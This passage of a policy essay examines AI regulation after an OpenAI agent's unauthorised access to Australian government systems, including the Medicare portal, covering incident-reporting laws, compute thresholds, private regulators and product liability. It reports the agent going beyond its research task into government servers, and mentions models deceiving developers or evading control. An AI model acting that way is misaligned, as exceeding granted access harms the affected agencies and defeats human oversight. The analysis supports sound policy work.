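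Medicare wasn't the only target. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI later named four agencies in connection with its models' activity in June.

### Australia's response and the law it plans

OpenAI apologised on 28 September and, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It set up an Australian taskforce on AI cyber risk, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in October. The government meanwhile told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

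The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", though it describes the company's cooperation since then as constructive. It also criticises the government, whose procedures for malicious attacks were good but weren't designed for an incident like this one. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, nobody considered its wider implications early on. The review recommends that Australia consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including incidents in which a model misbehaves without anyone intending harm.

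Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government announced an AI safety regulator on 10 November. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on developers that break safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents. The existing AI Safety Institute would assess the models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks, secure their models during development and after release, and keep disclosing their safety frameworks. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

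A deadline of "rapidly" will need to specify a length of time, because OpenAI could argue that 29 days was rapid for a company searching through billions of runs, and Services Australia would presumably disagree.

The review also suggests a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff bribe foreign officials. This could cover cases that hacking offences miss, because those usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and in this case perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

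The Australian Computer Society's chief executive, Prins Ralston, raised a practical objection, asking where the people who can test such models and investigate incidents would come from. The society represents technology workers, so it has an interest in the answer, but England's schools and Europe's late national authorities have shown that rules are hard to enforce when nobody is equipped to check compliance.

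### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

Australian law already imposes several duties to report data breaches and cyber attacks, but they generally fall on the organisation that suffers the incident.

Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if somebody gains access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. Here that would be Services Australia, but the agent doesn't seem to have reached personal information. Owners of critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72, but neither this duty nor the one in the Privacy Act binds the intruder.

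AI developers keep detailed logs, have lawyers and want to stay in business, so a reporting duty can work on them as it never would on a criminal gang. Several governments have created such a duty, and US medical device law has had a version for decades.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or tampered model weights or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
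| New York: RAISE Act | Much the same list, after amendments in 2026 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU: AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident, such as death, serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or, under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
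| US: medical device reporting | A device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if it happened again | The FDA | 30 days for the maker; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its four triggers are narrow, and three require somebody to have been hurt or a catastrophe to have happened. The fourth is closer to the Medicare case, since a model that gets around its developer's controls could be deceiving the developer. But OpenAI could argue, probably successfully, that its agent hadn't deceived anyone or that reading health statistics didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

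New York's RAISE Act, which doesn't take effect until January 2027, would probably have led to the same result. The version the state legislature first passed, in June 2025, was broader and covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that breaks into a government server while researching medicine prices closely fits the first part of that description. Amendments later replaced this provision with something close to California's list.

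The EU's rule is the most promising. The voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show they meet the Act, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI has signed the code, but it is unclear whether a breach with minor effects is "serious", whether a law about the European market covers a breach in Australia, and whether the agent ran on a model that OpenAI sells in Europe.

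The trigger for medical device reporting is worth copying for AI, although the rule wouldn't have applied to the Medicare breach because neither the agent nor the portal was a device. A device maker has to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A similar duty for AI would cover near misses. Albanese described the breach in roughly those terms when he said its direct implications were minor but similar incidents elsewhere might be more serious.

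If all four rules had applied and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's deadline, 17 August under the EU code, 27 August under California's deadline and 11 September under the ordinary 30-day deadline for devices. It sent its email on 10 September, which would have met only the device deadline.

Even the strictest of these deadlines would have saved only 26 of the 83 days. None would have covered the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because they all start when the company knows or decides that something has happened. A developer that rarely checks its logs would seldom find anything to report. A reporting deadline therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents, including some limit on how long their activity can go unreviewed.

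A report filed with California's emergency office might never have reached Canberra, because the law provides for sharing reports with other state bodies and the federal government but not with foreign victims. Services Australia needed the technical details first so that it could fix the flaw. Australia's law could require developers to notify the affected organisation as well as the regulator, and could name a contact point that is staffed at night.

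### Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

Incident reports are a small part of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. SB 53's main requirement is that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a very large model publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they test for catastrophic risks, what results would make them act, how they protect the model's weights from theft and how they would respond to an incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. The RAISE Act has similar requirements.

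SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the Medicare agent was one. A large developer must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

California lets each company decide what to promise in its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks those promises. The state therefore doesn't have to work out the best way to test a frontier model, which would soon be out of date anyway. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the duty. The frameworks are probably most useful to outside researchers, who can compare them and embarrass the companies with the weakest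 ones.

These frameworks are much less useful to a hospital. A framework that explains when a developer would stop releasing models that help make biological weapons doesn't help a pharmacist decide whether to trust a chatbot's answer about dosage.

### What suppliers can find out about a model

The EU does more for companies that build products on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, model developers have had to give these companies enough documentation to understand a model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The documentation includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output types, and the type and origin of its training data. Under the code of practice, developers should normally provide any further information these companies request within 14 days.

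The EU's documentation duties give the supplier of an AI tutor in Lyon a right that its competitor in Leeds lacks, and that right is firmer than the voluntary master files that the FDA has suggested. But the developer doesn't have to test the model on the supplier's task, so even complete documentation could fail to show how often the model tells a pupil that a wrong answer is right. The developer may also protect its trade secrets. Models released under free and open-source licences are mostly exempt from the documentation duties unless they fall into the EU's top tier.

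If a developer doesn't provide what the law requires, a supplier can complain to the AI Office. A small company may hesitate to do this when its whole product depends on the developer's goodwill.

### The 10^25 threshold

The EU puts heavier duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, meaning individual additions, multiplications and the like. For most language models a common approximation is

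training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that the model adjusts as it learns and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would use about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the line. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

A developer whose model reaches the EU's threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

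The number of operations is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. It has little to do with how people will use the model, so a small model that thousands of clinics rely on could stay below the threshold while a huge one that writes advertising copy goes over it. The Commission can deal with some of these cases by designating a smaller model, with reach as one criterion. It presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 business users in the EU have access to the model.

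A supplier that adapts a model rarely counts as its developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, it normally does so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A company that trains a chatbot further on a few thousand medical conversations will use far less than that, so the duties for the model stay with the original developer.

### What the AI Office can do about a bad model

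The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models began. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Office can demand documents, interview staff, ask for access to a model's source code, and test the model directly or through independent experts. The Commission can require a developer to fix a breach of its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine for a large company is 3% of turnover, the same as for high-risk systems. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

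No regulator in the earlier cases has comparable power over a model. The FDA can take a health chatbot off the market if it is a device, but it would have to act separately against each product built on the same model. Withdrawing the model would stop all of those products at once, including the useful ones. A hospital could lose its triage tool if the model behind it were withdrawn for being too good at writing malicious software. Withdrawal is therefore more credible as a threat than as a routine measure, and the Commission seems more likely to order companies to fix particular faults.

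### The White House accord

The US has no equivalent federal law. Instead, companies made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*.)

Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

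The voluntary accord goes further on audits than SB 53, which requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't set a date for hiring one. An auditor could check whether a developer reviews its AI agents' actions within days or only after a scandal. But the auditors are due to start a month before the minimum standards exist, and a company that withdraws from the accord doesn't face a fine. The accord's list of companies also omits Microsoft, which develops models and sells AI to many schools.

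### Catastrophes and ordinary harm

A doctor or teacher might reasonably object that these laws address the wrong dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

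Bad medical advice isn't on that list. Suppose an update makes a model more likely to agree with users, and over a year 60 people die because chatbots built on it agreed that their chest pain was indigestion. SB 53 wouldn't require a report, because the deaths would be separate incidents and the model wouldn't have carried out an attack or escaped anyone's control. If the same update caused half a million pupils to learn less algebra, no law in the table would require a report.

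The objection is correct about California and New York but weaker against the EU, where one person's death can be a serious incident and the definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public health. Even there, somebody has to connect the death to the model, and the code of practice focuses on weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

The usual reply is that catastrophes need their own law and sector regulators can handle the rest. That is fair for a fault in one product. A regulator examining an AI insulin coach, for example, will find an error in its instructions more easily than the model's developer would.

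Leaving each supplier to monitor its own product works badly when the fault is in the underlying model. Suppose 20 suppliers build health chatbots on one model, each chatbot has 10,000 conversations a week, and a new version of the model gives dangerous advice about blood thinners once in 50,000 conversations. Each supplier would see such an answer about once every five weeks, if it noticed it at all, and could easily take it for a fluke. Across all 20 products there would be four a week. Only somebody who can compare the products will see the pattern, and the developer is best placed to do that. PM&C's review likewise says that frontier developers have the greatest visibility of their models' behaviour and emerging risks.

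The Medicare breach supports this up to a point. Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, 12 weeks after it happened. But OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record it despite having all the logs, which suggests that a company with the best access to evidence isn't necessarily checking it. Developers also can't see everything. Some business customers have contracts that stop the developer from storing or reading their conversations, and a developer that can read an answer may never learn that the patient who received it went to hospital.

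The developer and its suppliers each hold part of the evidence. Under US device law, a hospital that learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's serious injury must tell the device's maker within ten working days. Lawmakers could also require suppliers to pass reports of serious harm to the model's developer, and the developer to warn every supplier using the same version. This would help clinics and schools more than another published framework. Schools could use the same system to report faults such as a tutor that starts giving away answers, though they would need a threshold to keep the number of reports manageable.

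### States, Congress and Anthropic's draft bill

The strongest US duties on developers come from two states, but the Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws. Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge these laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't override state laws by itself. Congress can, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed long freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill.

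At the moment, the states' laws on developers hardly conflict. New York amended its Act to resemble California's, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet both states' deadlines. This weakens the argument for overriding state laws. Supporters of an override say that a model is the same product in every state, and that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies and slow the US in its competition with China.

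Opponents of a federal override reply that Congress hasn't passed a comparable law, so overriding state laws now would leave nothing in their place. They also value states as places to try out rules. SB 53 offers a compromise by letting California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. California doesn't oppose overrides in principle, since the same law prevents its cities and counties from making new rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

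The wording of a federal override of state AI laws would matter a lot to patients and pupils. An override limited to catastrophic risks from frontier models would leave in place Illinois's limits on AI therapy and California's ban on chatbots posing as clinicians. An override of any state law "regulating AI" could remove both without replacing them.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would override some state laws and wouldn't require the organisations that evaluate models to have a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

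Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it conceded was "not precise enough".

Involving a court has some advantages. A government that could block any model on its own might use that power against a company it disliked, and blocking a widely used model would disrupt many hospitals and schools that had done nothing wrong. But "imminent" is a very demanding test. Before June 2026, it would have been hard to convince a judge that an agent researching medicine prices was about to break into a government server, and even afterwards nobody could have called the result a catastrophe. Under such a test, the government would have to rely on milder powers for nearly everything that goes wrong, including the power to require prompt reporting.

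## Writing rules that can keep up with the technology

If a government can't block a model until a catastrophe is imminent, as under Anthropic's draft bill, thousands of hospitals and schools may already depend on that model by then. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built their work and businesses around it, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

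The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped write, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. It adds that acting too early can also be harmful, because an ineffective rule may become entrenched.

### Where the timing arguments are weak

History contradicts the strongest form of Collingridge's dilemma. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that a new technology can have familiar dangers. People could predict that a new engine's exhaust would pollute the air without fully understanding the engine. Late control can also work. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and then made manufacturers clean them up. Estimated US deaths from coal power station pollution fell from 23,600 a year in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened.

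Much of this applies to AI in medicine and schools. Too much insulin is dangerous whoever recommends it, so a regulator can set a dose limit before it understands the model. Software is also easier to withdraw than a motorway. New York switched off AI features across a whole school system, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But neither decision stopped pupils from using chatbots at home, and habits are harder to reverse.

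Parson expects trouble with technologies, including AI, that are hard to define and whose risks depend on how people use them. "AI" refers to many different products, so a rule aimed at it can easily cover too much or too little.

A related argument is the pacing problem. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), citing the legal scholar Gary Marchant, describes how companies innovate faster than governments can respond through the political process. As a result, some rules become obsolete and some products have no rules at all.

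Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that law and technology aren't runners on the same track. She separates four problems that people lump together as "lag", and each has an example in AI:

- No rule covers a new kind of conduct. OpenAI probably had no duty to tell Australia that its agent had entered a Medicare portal.
- It is unclear how an old rule applies. A general chatbot may or may not be a medical device.
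- A rule covers too much or too little. Illinois restricts apps sold as therapy but not ChatGPT.
- A rule depends on an assumption that is no longer true. Device review assumes that a product stays largely the same after approval.

Faster legislation would help most with the first of these. A clear statement from the FDA could settle much of the uncertainty about chatbots without a new law. Bennett Moses also doubts that lawmakers can avoid these problems by not naming specific technologies, because they can't foresee what later technologies will do. The intended-use test names no technology, but it works badly for a product that people use for many purposes.

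Another objection, made in the Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018), is that the law doesn't need to match every invention because only some of the accidents people fear happen. That is a good reason not to write a rule for every new model, but a poor reason to wait when the harm is slow to appear or hard to undo, as when a child doesn't learn to read.

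### Measuring the lag

The table compares four of the cases. The last column counts new whole-number generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini between the first proposal and the start of the binding duty, or up to December 2026 if the duty hasn't started. It leaves out smaller releases such as GPT-4o.

| Rule | First proposal | First text | Binding duty | Model generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | February 2020 (white paper) | April 2021 | December 2027 | 13 so far |
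| FDA policy on changing AI devices | April 2019 (discussion paper) | April 2023 (draft guidance) | None; final guidance in December 2024 | 13 so far |
| England's school AI standards | June 2023 (call for evidence) | January 2025 | None; certification proposed in November 2026 | 10 so far |
| Utah's contract with Doctronic | May 2024 (law allowing such trials) | October 2025 | October 2025 | 3 |

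Since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, the three developers together have started a new generation of models about every four months on average. The EU will have taken nearly eight years to go from a white paper to binding rules for exam-marking software.

More law already applies than these figures suggest. Ordinary device law binds the makers of AI devices, and data protection law binds suppliers to English schools. Some rules also stay relevant when new models appear. The duty to tell pupils that software marked their essays would have made as much sense in 2020 as it does now.

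Some rules went out of date while lawmakers were still writing them. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Those duties started in August 2025, more than two years before the ones for exam marking, even though the Commission had proposed those first.

Utah was quickest because it needed only one company's consent and could change the terms later without asking the legislature. But the contract binds nobody else, and its first version set no minimum rate of physician agreement.

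### Rules that expire

An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. A review clause only requires officials to look at the rule again. Both are supposed to make governments use evidence that didn't exist when they wrote the rule.

Expiry dates on laws have had mixed results in other fields. In 1998 the US Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years to protect a young industry. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016, although the industry was no longer young. In July 2023, by contrast, the country's security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapsed because Congress didn't renew them in time.

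Expiry dates seem to work better when both the regulator and the companies lose something if the deadline passes. Every five years, Congress has to renew the fees that device makers pay the FDA, or the agency loses much of its money for reviewing devices and companies wait longer. Lawmakers have repeatedly used this deadline to update the FDA's powers. The current fees expire in September 2027, and Congress could use the renewal to settle whether the FDA may require the monitoring it wants for generative AI.

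Expiry clauses are safer for permissions than for protections. Utah's sandbox agreement is a permission, so if it expires, the ordinary licensing rules apply to Doctronic again. But if a safety duty has an expiry date, companies that dislike it only have to delay its renewal to escape it, so a review clause is usually the better choice for protections.

But officials can ignore a review clause. Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits for common air pollutants every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when it made the limit ten times stricter. It finished that review only because outsiders could sue and a court ordered it to.

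### Standards that an agency can rewrite

Lawmakers can write the goal into law and let an agency set the details. Georgetown Law's *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025) argues that regulators need the power to revise rules quickly and repeatedly, and the resources to do it well.

China has done this quickly for chatbots. Hadfield and Clark describe how its 2023 measures on generative AI set broad duties, such as avoiding discrimination, and how a standards body soon turned them into numerical requirements. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit is a good idea because it penalises overcaution, and England could copy it for its alerts about distressed pupils. Some of the Chinese rules also serve censorship, a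 goal that precise tests don't justify.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best evidence that adaptive rules can work. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of chemicals called CFCs. As the science and the substitutes improved, they agreed in 1990 to end most uses by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the deadline up to 1996. The treaty lets members tighten the timetable for a listed chemical without every parliament ratifying the change, but adding a new chemical requires ratification. The European Commission's power to add high-risk uses to the AI Act has a similar limit.

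The comparison has limits. Scientists could measure both CFCs and ozone, and only a few companies made the chemicals. Nobody has an equally good measure of how much AI affects children's learning, so an agency that revises its rules every year may be reacting to news coverage rather than evidence.

When rules are easy to change, agencies can loosen them as well as tighten them. The FDA changed its position on wristbands that estimate blood pressure within months, without first seeking public comment. Parson favours rules that can adapt, but acknowledges that they would move some power from elected lawmakers to technical experts, which raises serious questions about accountability. The shift would be easier to accept if agencies had to publish the evidence for each change and allow a short comment period, even for urgent changes.

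### Duties that start at a threshold

A trigger lets lawmakers write a duty before they know which product it will apply to. The EU's 10^25 threshold for training operations is one example. Its weakness is that developers learn to do more with less computing. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^25 operations today would then take

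10^25 / 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^24

after three years, well below the line, with the same ability to cause harm. A fixed threshold would miss it, so someone has to keep adjusting the number.

Lawmakers could instead base duties on a direct test of ability, such as whether a model can break into a practice computer network without help. Such a test is closer to the danger, but the developer usually runs it and has a reason not to try very hard. The test also becomes less useful once models have trained on similar tasks.

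Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed combining the two. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), he argues that models above a computing threshold should face mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Whether the developer could release a model would depend on the results. This seems better than relying on either measure alone, but a clinic could not use any of the four tests to find out whether a model gives safe advice about chest pain.

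A trigger based on the number of users is easy to measure and hard to hide. But it delays the duty until many people already rely on the product, which is the situation Collingridge warned about. It suits duties that a popular product can take on without disruption, such as reporting serious incidents, better than it suits a safety test that the product might fail.

### Private regulators with a government licence

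Hadfield and Clark think that hiring engineers into government won't be enough to produce good technical rules for AI, because public bodies aren't set up to take the risks that invention requires. They also think that leaving the job to industry would let companies make decisions that belong to voters. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.) They propose a market in regulation:

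1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of missed emergencies in health chatbots.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that result.
3. Every company in the field has to hire one of them and follow its requirements.
4. The regulators compete on cost and on better methods, and companies can switch between them.
5. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

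One private regulator might test chatbots with thousands of simulated patients, while another reviews samples of real conversations. If a new model made the simulated tests useless, the first regulator would have to replace them or lose its licence, and no legislature would need to act. The government would also supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

The obvious risk is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark discuss two precedents. Credit rating agencies gave inaccurate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, with little liability for mistakes and no formal oversight. US aviation officials relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work, without enough money to supervise it, before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. A regulatory market also needs enough customers. It might work for the many suppliers of AI tutors, but much less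 well for the few developers of frontier models, because a regulator that lost one as a customer could go out of business.

How the government pays private regulators could matter a great deal. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two methods. With a bounty, the government pays a regulator only when the regulator catches a company being unsafe. With a "vigilant incentive", the government pays unless it finds that the regulator missed something it should have caught.

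Suppose good testing costs a regulator $1 million a year, and the regulator earns a bounty for each violation it catches. Companies that know its tests are good behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses the $1 million. A regulator that does no testing also catches nobody, but loses nothing. Good regulators therefore cut back on testing, and companies start taking risks again. If the government instead pays each regulator $1.5 million and withholds it after a missed violation, a good regulator keeps $500,000 after testing costs, while a careless one risks losing the whole payment.

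These amounts are invented, but the reasoning follows the model. That reasoning depends on the government finding some of the violations that regulators miss, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, so the government would still need its own skilled testers.

California passed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one. A company may pay its verifier, but the fee can't depend on the result.

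Fathom, the group that sponsored the law, says independent verification "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law", according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The final text only partly supports this. A version from the summer required the state to review its standards at least once a year, but the law requires this only "regularly".

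An earlier draft would also have protected certified AI from claims for injury and property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* noted that Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier. Lawmakers were right to drop that protection, because an untested certification system could have left an injured patient with no remedy. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't decide the case.

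### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability depends less on prediction than any other remedy, because a court can ask whether a product was unreasonably dangerous even if nobody had imagined it when the law was written. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rushed responses to technology are the larger danger, because they can sacrifice the generality and durability of older law.

In the US, however, the older law is unclear about AI. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, doctors can face malpractice claims for relying on AI in good faith, while a doctrine that treats the doctor as an informed go-between often shields the manufacturer. If the software changes over time, the patient also has to find out which version was running.

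The EU's revised Product Liability Directive answers some of these questions. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. Software counts as a product, whether people download it or use it online, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

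The directive makes that proof easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. An update that changes a product substantially can also legally make it a new product, which restarts the ten-year period for claims.

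Suppose a supplier launches an insulin coach in Germany in 2027. A year later, it accepts a new version of the underlying model. The new version agrees too readily with patients, and one of them takes a dangerous dose. The supplier can't defend itself by saying the coach was safe at launch or that another company made the model. The patient may also be able to sue the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. If the supplier had instead kept an old model with a known dangerous fault, it could be liable for failing to update it. This liability helps offset the incentive the AI Act can give suppliers to leave an old system unchanged.

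The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover a pupil who learned less algebra or a town that evacuated too late because of a bad forecast, unless the error also caused one of those harms. A small supplier may go bankrupt before it pays. In most member states, manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence may be strongest for the newest models. Liability can therefore support rules made in advance, but it would be a poor substitute where a single mistake can kill.

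### Does constant revision favour large companies?

Every time a rule changes, companies have to read it, test their products again and update their documents. Much of this costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. A $100,000 cost would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, but 10% for one that brings in $1 million.

ArentFox Schiff's article applies this argument to the FDA's move towards continuous oversight. It cites industry estimates that a digital health start-up should expect to spend $75,000 to $250,000 on basic regulatory and security work, and over $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance. Hospitals then prefer suppliers that seem likely to keep up with the rules, which are usually the established ones. The article, written by a lawyer and an investment adviser who both work with healthcare companies, concludes that the rules are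 concentrating the market.

The cost argument is convincing, but the evidence that regulation causes the concentration is weaker. Much of that evidence concerns large investment deals and hospitals that buy AI from the company that already runs their patient records. Both could happen without FDA rules, because investors prefer large companies and changing a records system is expensive.

A market of large companies wouldn't necessarily be safer either. In a study cited in the article, publicly traded companies made just over half of the AI devices on the market but accounted for more than 90% of recall events. This doesn't prove that their products are worse, since they may be more widely used, but it also doesn't support the idea that patients gain when small companies leave.

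Supporters of revision can reply that fixed rules also protect established companies. For example, the EU's exemption for older systems spares these companies duties that later rivals must meet. The article also mentions that specialist firms might handle compliance for many small developers, although it is unclear whether such firms will appear soon enough.

Governments can reduce the cost by publishing test questions and sample documents, announcing changes on fixed dates, and requiring new tests only for the parts of a product that a change affects. They could also make a model's developer test each new version once and share the results with every supplier, so that 20 small companies don't each pay to find the same fault. Each supplier would still have to test its own instructions and filters, but that is a much smaller job than investigating a model it didn't build.
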